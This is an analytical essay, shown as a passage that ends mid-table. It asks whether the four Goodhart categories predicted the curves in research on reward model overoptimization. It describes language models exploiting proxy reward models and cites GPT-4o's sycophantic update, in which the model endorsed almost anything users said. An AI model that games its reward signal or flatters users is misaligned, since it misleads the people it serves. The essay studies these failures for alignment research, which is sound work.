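# Did the four categories of Goodhart's law yield quantitative predictions?

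## The four categories and what would count as a prediction

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they use it as a target. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, formulated it in 1975 with monetary policy in mind. People now apply it whenever someone optimizes a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal too difficult or too vague to measure, such as exam results for learning or a computed score for the quality of a chatbot's answers. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, argued that the law covers at least four different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, then classified them as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart.

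Four years later, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI measured a Goodhart failure in detail in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They optimized language models against a learned score and found that true quality, as their experiment defined it, first rose and then fell. They fitted equations to the curves and, in discussing the results, interpreted the terms as effects of regressional and extremal Goodhart.

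A quantitative prediction here means a stated number, curve or threshold that someone derives before seeing the relevant data and that the data could contradict. The four categories can be tested more cleanly than most conceptual schemes, because the taxonomy was public for years before the experiment and came with small mathematical models, and the experiment produced curves with measured coefficients. One can therefore work out what each category's model implied for such a curve and compare, to see whether the categories predicted the results or only named them afterward. Gao and colleagues wanted "to predict how much a learned model can be safely optimized against", and for that purpose a list of the ways things go wrong is much less useful than an estimate of when they will.

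### From one law to four mechanisms

Goodhart introduced the law at a conference on monetary economics in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia (1990), in a bibliography of its own research, traces the first reference to his paper on British monetary management. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." Central banks had begun to use the growth of the money supply to guide policy, and each had picked the monetary aggregate with the steadiest past relation to national income. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the aggregates chosen as targets. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person recollection reposted on a central-banking blog, describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

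In that form, the law gives only a direction, collapse, without a rate, a threshold or an explanation. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is even less precise. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published this restatement in 1997, and Gao and colleagues quote her wording.

Goodhart's law can yield a quantitative prediction when the model is specific enough. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models people who face a scoring algorithm and can doctor their own data at a known cost. Suppose that cost grows with the square of the doctoring, and the statistician has fitted the algorithm by ridge regression, a method that caps the sum of the squared coefficients. The scores are then too high by exactly t/c, where t is the cap and c sets how expensive doctoring is, so doubling c halves the bias. A survey of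 loan applicants could prove this wrong. To derive the prediction, Hennessy and Goodhart had to assume one mechanism and a specific form for the cost. Garrabrant's earlier division of the law into mechanisms looks like a step towards this kind of prediction.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator, their word for whoever is optimizing, who cares about a goal G but can see only a proxy M. In the basic case, the regulator picks a cut-off and keeps only the states of the world where M exceeds it. A Goodhart effect occurs when this kind of optimization makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse. They concede in a footnote that nobody had laid out the older terms formally, so their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. MIRI's announcement of their paper, *New paper* (2018), illustrates all four categories with basketball.

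Regressional Goodhart arises because anyone who selects on an imperfect proxy also selects for the gap between the proxy and the goal. In the simple model, the proxy M equals the goal G plus normally distributed noise. States with a very high M tend to have both high G and high noise, so G predictably falls short of M. For example, height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably play worse than the best player of the day, who was six feet three.

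In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, reached 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. The old relation can fail because the regulator learned a simplification that was accurate only for ordinary cases, or because the relation itself changes at a boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant model the boundary case as G = M + x when M is at most a, and G = M + y when M is greater than a. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant wrote with Abram Demski, compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. It warns that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply as a system scales up.

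Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene, whereas the two mechanisms above need only selection among states that already occur. A proxy M and a goal G may move together because one causes the other or because both have a common cause. If the regulator raises M directly, by a route that does not pass through G, G stays where it was. In MIRI's example, a person who wants to be taller notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball, mistaking an effect of height for a cause.

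Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goals. In the simplest version, the regulator rewards a high M, so the agent's new goal equals its old goal plus M. The agent then raises M by whatever means suit it, which may involve any of the other three mechanisms. For example, aspiring professionals who know that scouts look for height might lie about theirs.

The boundaries between these categories are less firm than the definitions suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the forms often occur together. They also describe cases in which a regulator misunderstands the causal structure but selects without intervening, and they count the resulting failure as regressional or extremal. A shortfall in the goal is therefore not enough to identify the mechanism that produced it, and testing the taxonomy requires a further observation that distinguishes the possible mechanisms.

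### Optimizing against a reward model

The proxy in the 2022 experiment was a reward model, which is itself trained by machine learning. A language model responds to a piece of text, the prompt, partly by chance, so one prompt can lead to many responses, each with its own probability. Researchers call this assignment of probabilities the model's policy. To improve a policy, they need to measure how good a response is, and asking people every time is slow and expensive. They therefore show people pairs of responses, record which one people prefer in each pair, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number.

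That number is the proxy. The true goal is what people would actually want, which no experiment can query thousands of times. Gao and colleagues therefore used a larger, fixed reward model in place of human judges. Its score, the gold reward, stands for the true goal. Overoptimization means optimizing the proxy past the point where the gold reward stops rising or begins to fall. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on training language models, explains how this differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model gets better at earning a high proxy score, even on new prompts, but that score no longer tracks what people want.

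Researchers commonly apply the pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the researcher draws n responses from the policy, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one, leaving the policy unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. After many rounds, the policy may differ greatly from the original.

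Plotting gold reward against optimization requires a measure of how much optimization has taken place. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. To calculate it, one divides the probability of each response under the optimized policy by its probability under the starting policy, takes the logarithm, and averages the result over the responses the optimized policy generates. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

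For best-of-n sampling there is a neat formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Each possible response has a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the starting policy's output that scores no higher. A single draw's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of n draws ranks at or below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n for the best of n draws, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post that preceded the 2022 paper by some months, gives a rougher intuition: choosing the best of n resembles taking the top 1/n of the distribution, which would give a divergence of log n nats, slightly more than the exact answer.

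Gao and colleagues plot their results against d, the square root of the KL divergence, reasoning that KL behaves like a squared distance.

| n | KL (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

Each tenfold increase in n adds only a little over two nats of KL divergence, so optimizing hard with best-of-n sampling takes a great deal of compute. OpenAI reports typically reaching about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to decline. Reaching 10 nats with best-of-n would require about 60,000 responses per prompt. However, a nat does not have the same effect under both methods, so comparing their KL can mislead.

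People long overlooked that the formula gives an upper bound on the KL divergence and not, in general, its exact value, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Suppose a model can answer only yes or no, with equal probability, and the reward model prefers yes. At most, the policy can answer yes every time, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is close to the true value when repeated draws of the same response are very unlikely. Their inequality implies that the error at n = 1,000 stays below 0.01 nats if no single response has a probability above about five in a billion. A response of a paragraph or more should usually meet that condition, so the values in the table are probably accurate for the kind of text Gao and colleagues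 studied.

### Four grades of prediction

A fair verdict on the taxonomy has to distinguish four grades of prediction, each more demanding than the one before.

1. Naming. A researcher can look at a failure and say which category it belongs to.
2. Direction. From the category, a researcher can say in advance which way some quantity will move: that the gold reward will fall short of the proxy, for instance, or that a given remedy will narrow the gap.
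3. Shape. The category implies the form of a curve. The gold reward might climb in a straight line with the proxy, or bend over smoothly, or drop at a break.
4. Number. The category, together with things one can measure beforehand, implies a value: a slope, the d at which the gold reward peaks, the size of the loss at a given n.

The categories are easy to apply after a failure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it endorse almost anything a user told it, and withdrew the update three days later. Lambert, drawing on the company's own account, explains that a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the other signals in training. The failure fits regressional Goodhart, because a thumbs-up was a noisy sign of a helpful answer. It also fits extremal Goodhart, because training pushed the model's answers into a range where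 approval no longer tracked helpfulness, and causal Goodhart, because flattery raises approval without making the answer more helpful. OpenAI could not have used any of the three labels to work out beforehand how much weight it could safely give the ratings.

Identifying a case as regressional Goodhart is not enough to predict even whether more selection will help or hurt, because that depends on the distribution of the noise. In the goal-plus-noise model behind this category, normal noise produces only a mild effect, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that noise with a thick enough tail makes the proxy and the goal correlate negatively among the highest-scoring cases.

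To earn any of the three higher grades, a forecast must also depend on the category. Gao and colleagues made one forecast that meets every other condition. They chose the form of their best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it at n = 60,000. The forecast succeeded, but it came from the fitted curve and would have been the same if nobody had divided Goodhart's law into four categories. The condition is hardest to apply to regressional Goodhart, because its simple model is ordinary statistics that long predates the name.

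In their 2018 paper, revised in 2019, Manheim and Garrabrant set out to distinguish failures that ambiguous terminology had led people to confuse, and to "specify more clearly how they occur". They hoped the result would be "useful to explain many situations of interest" in policy, machine learning and AI alignment, but they did not promise forecasts. Their models include the variance of the noise, a boundary a, and offsets x and y on either side of it, but they assign these quantities no values and describe no procedure for estimating them from data. Their wording is also mostly cautious. They write that extreme worlds "may be very different" from ordinary ones and that heavy intervention "can be less effective" than moderate intervention, claims that are compatible with almost any outcome. Their firmest claim is that regressional Goodhart "cannot be avoided": any inexact proxy, however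 good, will diverge from the goal in the tail.

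## The 2022 overoptimization experiment and where the categories enter it

Before October 2022, researchers had often seen a language model's quality fall while its reward-model score kept rising, but nobody had measured the effect carefully. Gao and colleagues could do so because they used a gold reward model instead of people to judge the responses.

### A synthetic judge

The experiment copied the setting of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow written instructions. The gold model was InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, so even the largest was half the size of the model it was trained to imitate. Gao and colleagues excluded two smaller proxies because they did little better than guessing and didn't fit the trend.

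To make training data, the researchers took two of the policy's responses to the same prompt, scored both with the gold model and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons and set aside a tenth for validation. Human labelers disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves, but the gold model's labels always matched its scores. Any error in a proxy therefore came from its limited size, its limited data or randomness in training, not from inconsistent labels. This matters for regressional Goodhart, which depends on noise in the proxy.

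Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and a few used one with 6 billion. Both had learned from human-written answers. Gao and colleagues optimized the policies by best-of-n sampling and by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Developers often add a penalty to PPO that grows with the KL divergence, to keep the policy near its starting point. Gao and colleagues set this penalty to zero in all but one set of runs, because it raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without measurably improving the gold reward. The penalty affected the gold reward much as stopping early did, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

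After the runs, they shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy's average was zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 therefore means that a policy's average gold score is one standard deviation above the starting policy's.

Results for a single prompt are erratic, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. For example, Gao and colleagues used a proxy model with 12 million parameters to score answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 responses, it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, and the gold score was back up to 0.55.

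### Two fitted laws and their peaks

For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward R follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficients α and β take different values for the two methods and may also vary with the proxy's size and training data. In both formulas the bracket is the average gold reward gained per unit of d. Under best-of-n it starts at α and falls in a straight line. Under reinforcement learning it falls with the logarithm of d, steeply at first and then more and more gently.

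Each law implies a point at which optimization should stop. The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/2β, where the curve peaks at a height of α²/4β. (A caption in the paper labels α/2β as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero at d = exp(α/β − 1). At that distance the bracketed term in the formula, α − β log d, equals β, so the peak height is β exp(α/β − 1).

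The table works through one example of each. The coefficients are round numbers chosen for the arithmetic, not values from the experiment.

| | Best-of-n, α = 1, β = 0.2 | Reinforcement learning, α = 1, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2.50 | 4.48 |
| KL at the peak (nats) | 6.25 | 20.1 |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| d at which the gain is gone | 5.00 | 12.2 |

In the best-of-n example, quality peaks at about n = 1,400 and falls back to that of the starting policy at twice the peak distance. Under reinforcement learning, it returns to that level at e times the peak distance, or about 2.7 times, whatever the coefficients.

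The reinforcement-learning peak is also much more sensitive to β. If β falls by an eighth in both examples, the best-of-n peak moves from 6.25 to 8.2 nats, while the reinforcement-learning peak moves from 20 to 41. A developer therefore needs an accurate value of β to know when to stop. A developer who knows only that β is positive can predict that the gold reward will eventually fall, but not when.

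Gao and colleagues could supply such values because the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. As proxies grew, β fell under both methods. For reinforcement learning, a single α served for every size, so only β changed with proxy size. One could then estimate the peak for an untested proxy size.

Results were less regular when the amount of training data or the size of the policy varied. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely improved on chance. More data helped, but the coefficients followed no simple rule. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization than the smaller one. It did not seem to exploit the proxy faster, since its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

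Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve a similar effect, so the value of d at which overoptimization starts under one method cannot serve as a general threshold for Goodhart effects. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### Where the advance prediction came from

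Gao and colleagues write that they chose the two formulas "through experimentation" with all their curves for different proxy sizes and amounts of data. An appendix describes some of the search for the reinforcement-learning law. The logarithmic form has an infinite slope at d = 0, which is implausible, so they looked for a form with a finite slope there. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but the resulting curve extrapolated substantially worse. A power law, d(α − βd^γ), also has a finite slope but needs a third coefficient, and its best fits had a small γ, where it is almost indistinguishable from the logarithmic form. They kept the logarithm and noted that it probably fails near the origin.

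Setting γ = 1 in the same power law gives the best-of-n law, so the two formulas belong to one family. The criteria for choosing within that family were fit, extrapolation, behavior at the origin and the number of free coefficients, none of which refers to a kind of Goodhart effect.

Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n law using data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then collected data up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the curve fitted to the lower range still held. They may have picked 60,000 because an earlier OpenAI post had given it as the n needed to match the KL divergence that reinforcement learning typically reached before the true objective declined. They fairly call the result "a true advance prediction". The reinforcement-learning law has a weaker claim to being one. In the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2023,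 Gao and colleagues add that they chose its form after seeing the entire data set. They then fitted the coefficients to part of the data and checked the curve against the rest.

A sixtyfold increase in n raises d only from 2.43 to 3.16, an extension of 30 percent. The prediction could still have failed over that range. Suppose the true best-of-n curve is the one in the table, with α = 1 and β = 0.2. A curve of the logarithmic form, with α of about 0.82 and β of about 0.35, matches it at n = 10 and n = 1,000 and stays within about 0.04 of it in between. The two would be difficult to tell apart in noisy data. At n = 60,000, however, the best-of-n law gives a gold reward of 1.16 and is already past its peak, while the logarithmic curve gives 1.34 and is still rising.

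The four categories could not have helped anyone choose between those curves, because both rise and then fall, both have an α and a β, and both would have received the same labels. A researcher who expected extremal Goodhart would have expected a decline at some point, but would have had no reason to place it before or after n = 60,000. The prediction reached the grades of shape and number without the categories.

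### Coefficients with names

Gao and colleagues use the taxonomy in the discussion, after the results. They call Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme "one useful taxonomy" and go through its categories in turn. The scheme may have influenced them earlier, but in the paper they use the categories to interpret coefficients they had already obtained.

| Category | Reading in October 2022 | ICML version, 2023 |
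|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The gap between the proxy score's slope and α | Still there |
| Extremal | Most of β, and the fall in gold reward | Gone |
| Causal | Similar in behavior to regressional, with no term of its own | Gone |
| Adversarial | Absent, because the models are too weak | Gone, except as a topic for future work |

Gao and colleagues begin their regressional reading with the goal-plus-noise model. For normal or tightly bounded noise, they prove a formula that implies the gold reward must keep rising with the proxy score. In the experiment the gold reward fell, so either the noise did not meet those assumptions or some other mechanism was at work. Since the proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, one can also compare its slope with α, the slope of the linear part of the gold reward. They write that the difference "can be interpreted as the amount of regressional Goodhart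 occurring".

That subtraction is only approximate, because the slope from which one subtracts α is a rough description of the proxy scores. Gao and colleagues report that they found no satisfactory formula for those scores, and that a straight line in particular did not fit them well under best-of-n.

A further difficulty with the reinforcement-learning law is that the split between α and β depends on the unit of KL divergence. In the best-of-n law, α is the initial slope, before any decline sets in. In the logarithmic law, it is the gold reward at d = 1, and the unit determines where d = 1 falls. Measuring in bits instead of nats would give the same curve with different coefficients. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, α would become 0.89. Rescaling the axis alone would make it 0.83, and the other 0.06 comes from β. Changing the unit would thus shift part of the loss from the regressional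 account to the extremal one without changing the experiment, which would be strange if the coefficients measured two separate mechanisms.

For extremal Goodhart, Gao and colleagues propose that optimization moves the policy's responses away from those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length even beyond the point where extra words help. They expect this kind of failure to be the main cause of the fall in gold reward and to account for most of β, and they interpret the decrease of β in larger proxies as improving robustness. This is a reasonable guess, but they report no separate measurement of how far the responses moved outside the proxy's training data, which they would need to test whether β tracks that distance.

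Gao and colleagues give no coefficient for causal Goodhart, which they treat as a generalization of regressional Goodhart. Their example is again length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, in which case selecting for length alone adds nothing. They write that causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments. If so, the gap between the proxy's slope and α contains both effects in unknown shares. They set adversarial Goodhart aside because, they say, their models could not deliberately manipulate the proxy, and they warn that the laws may break down for models that can.

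The mapping supports one prediction, that repeatedly retraining the reward model should shrink the β part of the loss and leave the α part unchanged. Otherwise it only redescribes the fits. Two coefficients cannot separate four mechanisms, and both laws would be the same if the labels were swapped.

Much of this passage did not reach the ICML version. Gao and colleagues still list all four categories there and keep the regressional formula and the interpretation of α, but they cut the paragraphs that tied β to extremal Goodhart and those on causal and adversarial Goodhart. They give no reason for the cut, and the conference's page limit may be the only one. However, regressional Goodhart, the only category they kept beyond the list, is also the only one for which they had derived an equation. The ICML version also adds a caution that the synthetic method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization,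 and that the underestimate probably worsens as the proxy approaches the gold model's size.

Gao had presented the mapping as tentative when he announced the paper on the forum LessWrong under the name leogao. He wrote of "initial correspondences" between the formulas and the taxonomy, and suspected that the formulas had deeper theoretical reasons behind them. One reader replied that the interpretation made no sense to them, because they saw no reason why the different Goodhart effects should be "so neatly" separable. The answer was that some subset of regressional Goodhart, where the proxy is the gold reward plus noise that satisfies the assumptions of the proof, can be cleanly separated, but "the rest is a bit blurry."

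The reader said they would try to think of a counterexample but never gave one, so one side of the exchange rests on intuition and the other is a concession. The concession is still substantial, because it leaves the extremal reading of β without a clean definition and limits the regressional reading to a kind of noise that nobody had shown to be present in the proxies. Another reply in the thread divides the problem differently: the reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar responses, it fits its training data imperfectly, and the data may not reflect what people want. Each of these is a gap between two identifiable things, so it is easier to see what to measure.

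### Measurements since 2022

The hump-shaped curve has held up better than the exact formulas. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The reinforcement-learning law fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a hump in d but don't favor the reinforcement-learning law's logarithm over a quadratic in d.

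*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied retraining in simulations with a gold model. It found that overoptimization diminished over successive rounds, with the improvement leveling off after three.

The 2022 experiment did not yield a clean rule for the amount of training data, but a later paper derives one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Under this assumption, a policy that has moved K nats from a starting policy with no information about the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K). Since d is the square root of K, this ceiling is linear in d, like the first part of the best-of-n law. A data set of M comparisons imposes a second ceiling, which grows only with the square root of log M.

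Aouad and colleagues tested the second ceiling with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, the peak gold reward closely followed the square root of log M, with an R² (the share of variation the curve explains) of 0.97 to 0.99. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost equally well, with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than that for slow growth. They derived the formula from information theory, and they cite Manheim and Garrabrant as background but use none of the four categories in the derivation.

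Gao and colleagues conjectured in the 2022 paper that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, and found weak support for this. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) provide more recent relevant evidence in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, which studies language models that compare two stories and write a verdict. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test set. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained against judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak score from a 32-billion-parameter gold model. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. At least in that setting, a judge's accuracy before optimization was a poor predictor of the results of optimizing against it.

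The most demanding forecasts come from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They edited reward models to change how much these favored features such as headers and bullet lists, and fixed their forecasts before starting any of 54 reinforcement-learning runs. To make the forecasts, they sampled responses from the current policy and calculated how strongly each feature covaried with the change in reward among responses to the same prompt. A feature that tends to appear in responses whose scores rose should become more common.

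The forecasts gave the right direction in all 20 cases where they agreed across the six starting policies. With one scaling coefficient fitted per feature, they explained 82 percent of the standardized change after 200 steps of training. For the gap between proxy and gold reward, the same calculation ranked the edits almost correctly over the first 30 steps, but by step 200 the ranking of the experimental edits had reversed. Wang and colleagues mention the Goodhart taxonomy in their survey of related work. They take the forecasting formula from reinforcement learning theory, and it has parallels in economics and evolutionary biology.

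## Regressional Goodhart: the category with a formula

Regressional Goodhart has the simplest model of the four categories, and it is specific enough to yield a number. Manheim and Garrabrant assume that the proxy equals the goal plus normal noise, and conclude that selecting high scores raises the goal but leaves it below the proxy. These conclusions give the direction of each effect but not its size. Calculating the size of the shortfall requires assuming that the goal is normally distributed too.

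### From noise to a slope

Suppose that a response's proxy score equals its gold reward plus independent noise, and that both vary normally around an average of zero. If a response scores 4, part of that is quality and part is luck. For normal variables, the expected split follows the variances:

expected gold reward = proxy score × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

The fraction, called the shrinkage factor, equals the square of the correlation ρ between gold reward and proxy. Because the noise is independent, the covariance of the two scores is Var(gold). Dividing it by the product of their standard deviations gives ρ, and squaring ρ gives the fraction. Gao and colleagues prove the formula in an appendix, where the proof for the normal case takes one line and relies on standard properties of normal distributions.

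The factor ρ² is the same at every score, so a response that scores 8 has twice the expected gold reward of one that scores 4. Best-of-n sampling chooses by score alone, so the gain in gold reward is ρ² times the gain in proxy score for any n, and the gold reward never falls as n grows. The formula is less reliable for reinforcement learning, because training may favor some responses over others with the same score.

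In the following example, gold reward and noise both have a variance of 1, so the factor is one half.

| n | d | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Gold gain divided by d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.94 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 6.04 | 3.02 | 0.96 |

The last column barely changes, so the gold reward is close to a straight line in d. In the best-of-n law, α would be a little over 0.9 and β about zero. Selecting on the gold reward itself would also give a nearly straight line, with a slope of 1.30 to 1.35. The line is nearly straight because we are picking the largest of many normal variables, and the noise only makes it less steep.

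### The forecast this allows

A researcher can measure ρ before optimizing anything by scoring a sample of responses from the starting policy with both the proxy and the gold model, then comparing the scores within each prompt, since best-of-n chooses among answers to the same prompt. The forecast is that the gold reward will rise ρ² times as fast as the proxy score, or 0.64 times as fast if ρ is 0.8. Reward models have arbitrary units, so it is safer to express each gain in standard deviations of that model's scores under the starting policy, which makes the forecast ratio ρ instead of ρ². Such a forecast would reach the grade of number, and a curve that bent or had the wrong slope would refute it.

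Gao and colleagues report no such test, although their responses had both scores. They measure regressional Goodhart as the proxy's slope minus α, using the curves after optimization. This measure also requires a single slope for the proxy, but the proxy's scores under best-of-n were slightly concave in d, so the slope depends on where one measures it.

Under best-of-n, the proxy's curve depends only on how its scores are distributed under the starting policy. Normally distributed scores would give a line that bends very slightly upward, so the observed downward bend means that very high scores were rarer than a normal distribution implies. The simple model assumes normal gold rewards plus normal noise, which would make the proxy scores normal too. The proxy curve alone therefore shows that at least one of the model's assumptions was false in that experiment.

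The units cause another difficulty. After the runs, Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy so that its score differences matched the gold model's degree of confidence as well as possible. In the simple model, this rescaling would multiply the proxy score by roughly the shrinkage factor. The difference between the proxy and gold slopes would then be close to zero however noisy the proxy was.

The nearest thing to a proper test came two years later. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, asked whether a reward model's accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly, can predict how well optimization against it will go. They assumed that only regressional Goodhart was at work and that gold reward and noise were normal, and derived the relation between accuracy and the shrinkage factor. They solved it numerically, but it has a closed form:

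shrinkage factor = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½))

If a proxy ranks 75 percent of pairs correctly, half of its apparent gain should be real. If it ranks 90 percent correctly, about 90 percent of the gain should be real.

To compare this with data, they trained ten reward models with 8 billion parameters each, flipping a different share of the training labels for each one. Each model served as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. They ran best-of-n up to n = 1,280 on 2,733 prompts. Some pairs were far from the predicted curve. The gold reward hardly dropped as optimization increased when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but it declined noticeably for nearly every proxy when the gold model was trained with 15 percent of its labels flipped.

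Wen and colleagues attribute the well-behaved case to regressional Goodhart and suggest that other Goodhart effects explain the rest. That reading makes the taxonomy impossible to refute, because any departure from the formula is assigned to another category. The formula can be refuted, and it failed for some pairs. Part of the mismatch may come from units, however, because Wen and colleagues normalized the reward scores before estimating the ratio of gold to proxy gains. If that means they gave both scores the same variance, the model predicts a ratio of ρ, not ρ², which at 75 percent accuracy is 0.71 instead of 0.5. A decline in gold reward is a more serious failure, since no choice of units can turn a predicted rise into a fall.

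### An old result under a new name

Statisticians knew the shrinkage formula long before anyone applied it to reward models. In the 1880s Francis Galton found that unusually tall parents tend to have children who are tall but closer to the average. He called this effect regression, and the category is named after it.

Decision analysts know a closely related effect as the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, traces the term to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. *Optimizer's curse*, an online reference entry, reproduces their simplest example. An analyst estimates the value of three projects, all worth zero, with independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that project should expect its value to fall short of the estimate by 0.85. This is best-of-n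 with n = 3 and a gold variance of zero, so the shrinkage factor is zero and the whole apparent gain is noise.

Smith and Winkler's remedy was to combine each estimate with what one knew beforehand, which means multiplying by the shrinkage factor when the distributions are normal. This bears on Manheim and Garrabrant's claim that regressional Goodhart cannot be avoided. Shrinking the scores removes the disappointment, because the analyst now expects the value the chosen option will have on average. But if every option is equally noisy, shrinking leaves their order unchanged, and the analyst picks the same option. The correction can lead to a better choice only when some estimates are noisier than others.

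These ideas were already familiar on LessWrong, where Garrabrant first posted the taxonomy in December 2017. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* had introduced readers there to Smith and Winkler's work six years earlier. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014), also on LessWrong, explained why the best performers in a field seldom have the most extreme value of any one trait that helps. For example, far more people are very tall than extremely tall, so the larger group is more likely to include someone who is also exceptionally fast and skilled. Manheim and Garrabrant credit this post and give "Tails come apart" as another name for their category.

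The taxonomy does not include the shrinkage formula. A statistician who had never heard of the taxonomy could have written down the forecast ratio in 2022 using the same assumptions. The category's contribution was to list regression to the mean with three other reasons a proxy can fail. That may help someone remember to check for it, but it doesn't change the forecast.

### When the noise is not normal

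The result that gold reward never falls depends on the shape of the noise. Suppose gold reward still has a variance of 1 and the noise is independent of it. For 999 responses in 1,000, the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. For the remaining one, the proxy glitches and the standard deviation is 5. The overall correlation between proxy and gold reward is 0.89, so the formula predicts a gold reward of about 4.7 for a response with a proxy score of 6.

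| Proxy score | Forecast from the correlation | Actual expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 4.7 | 0.25 |

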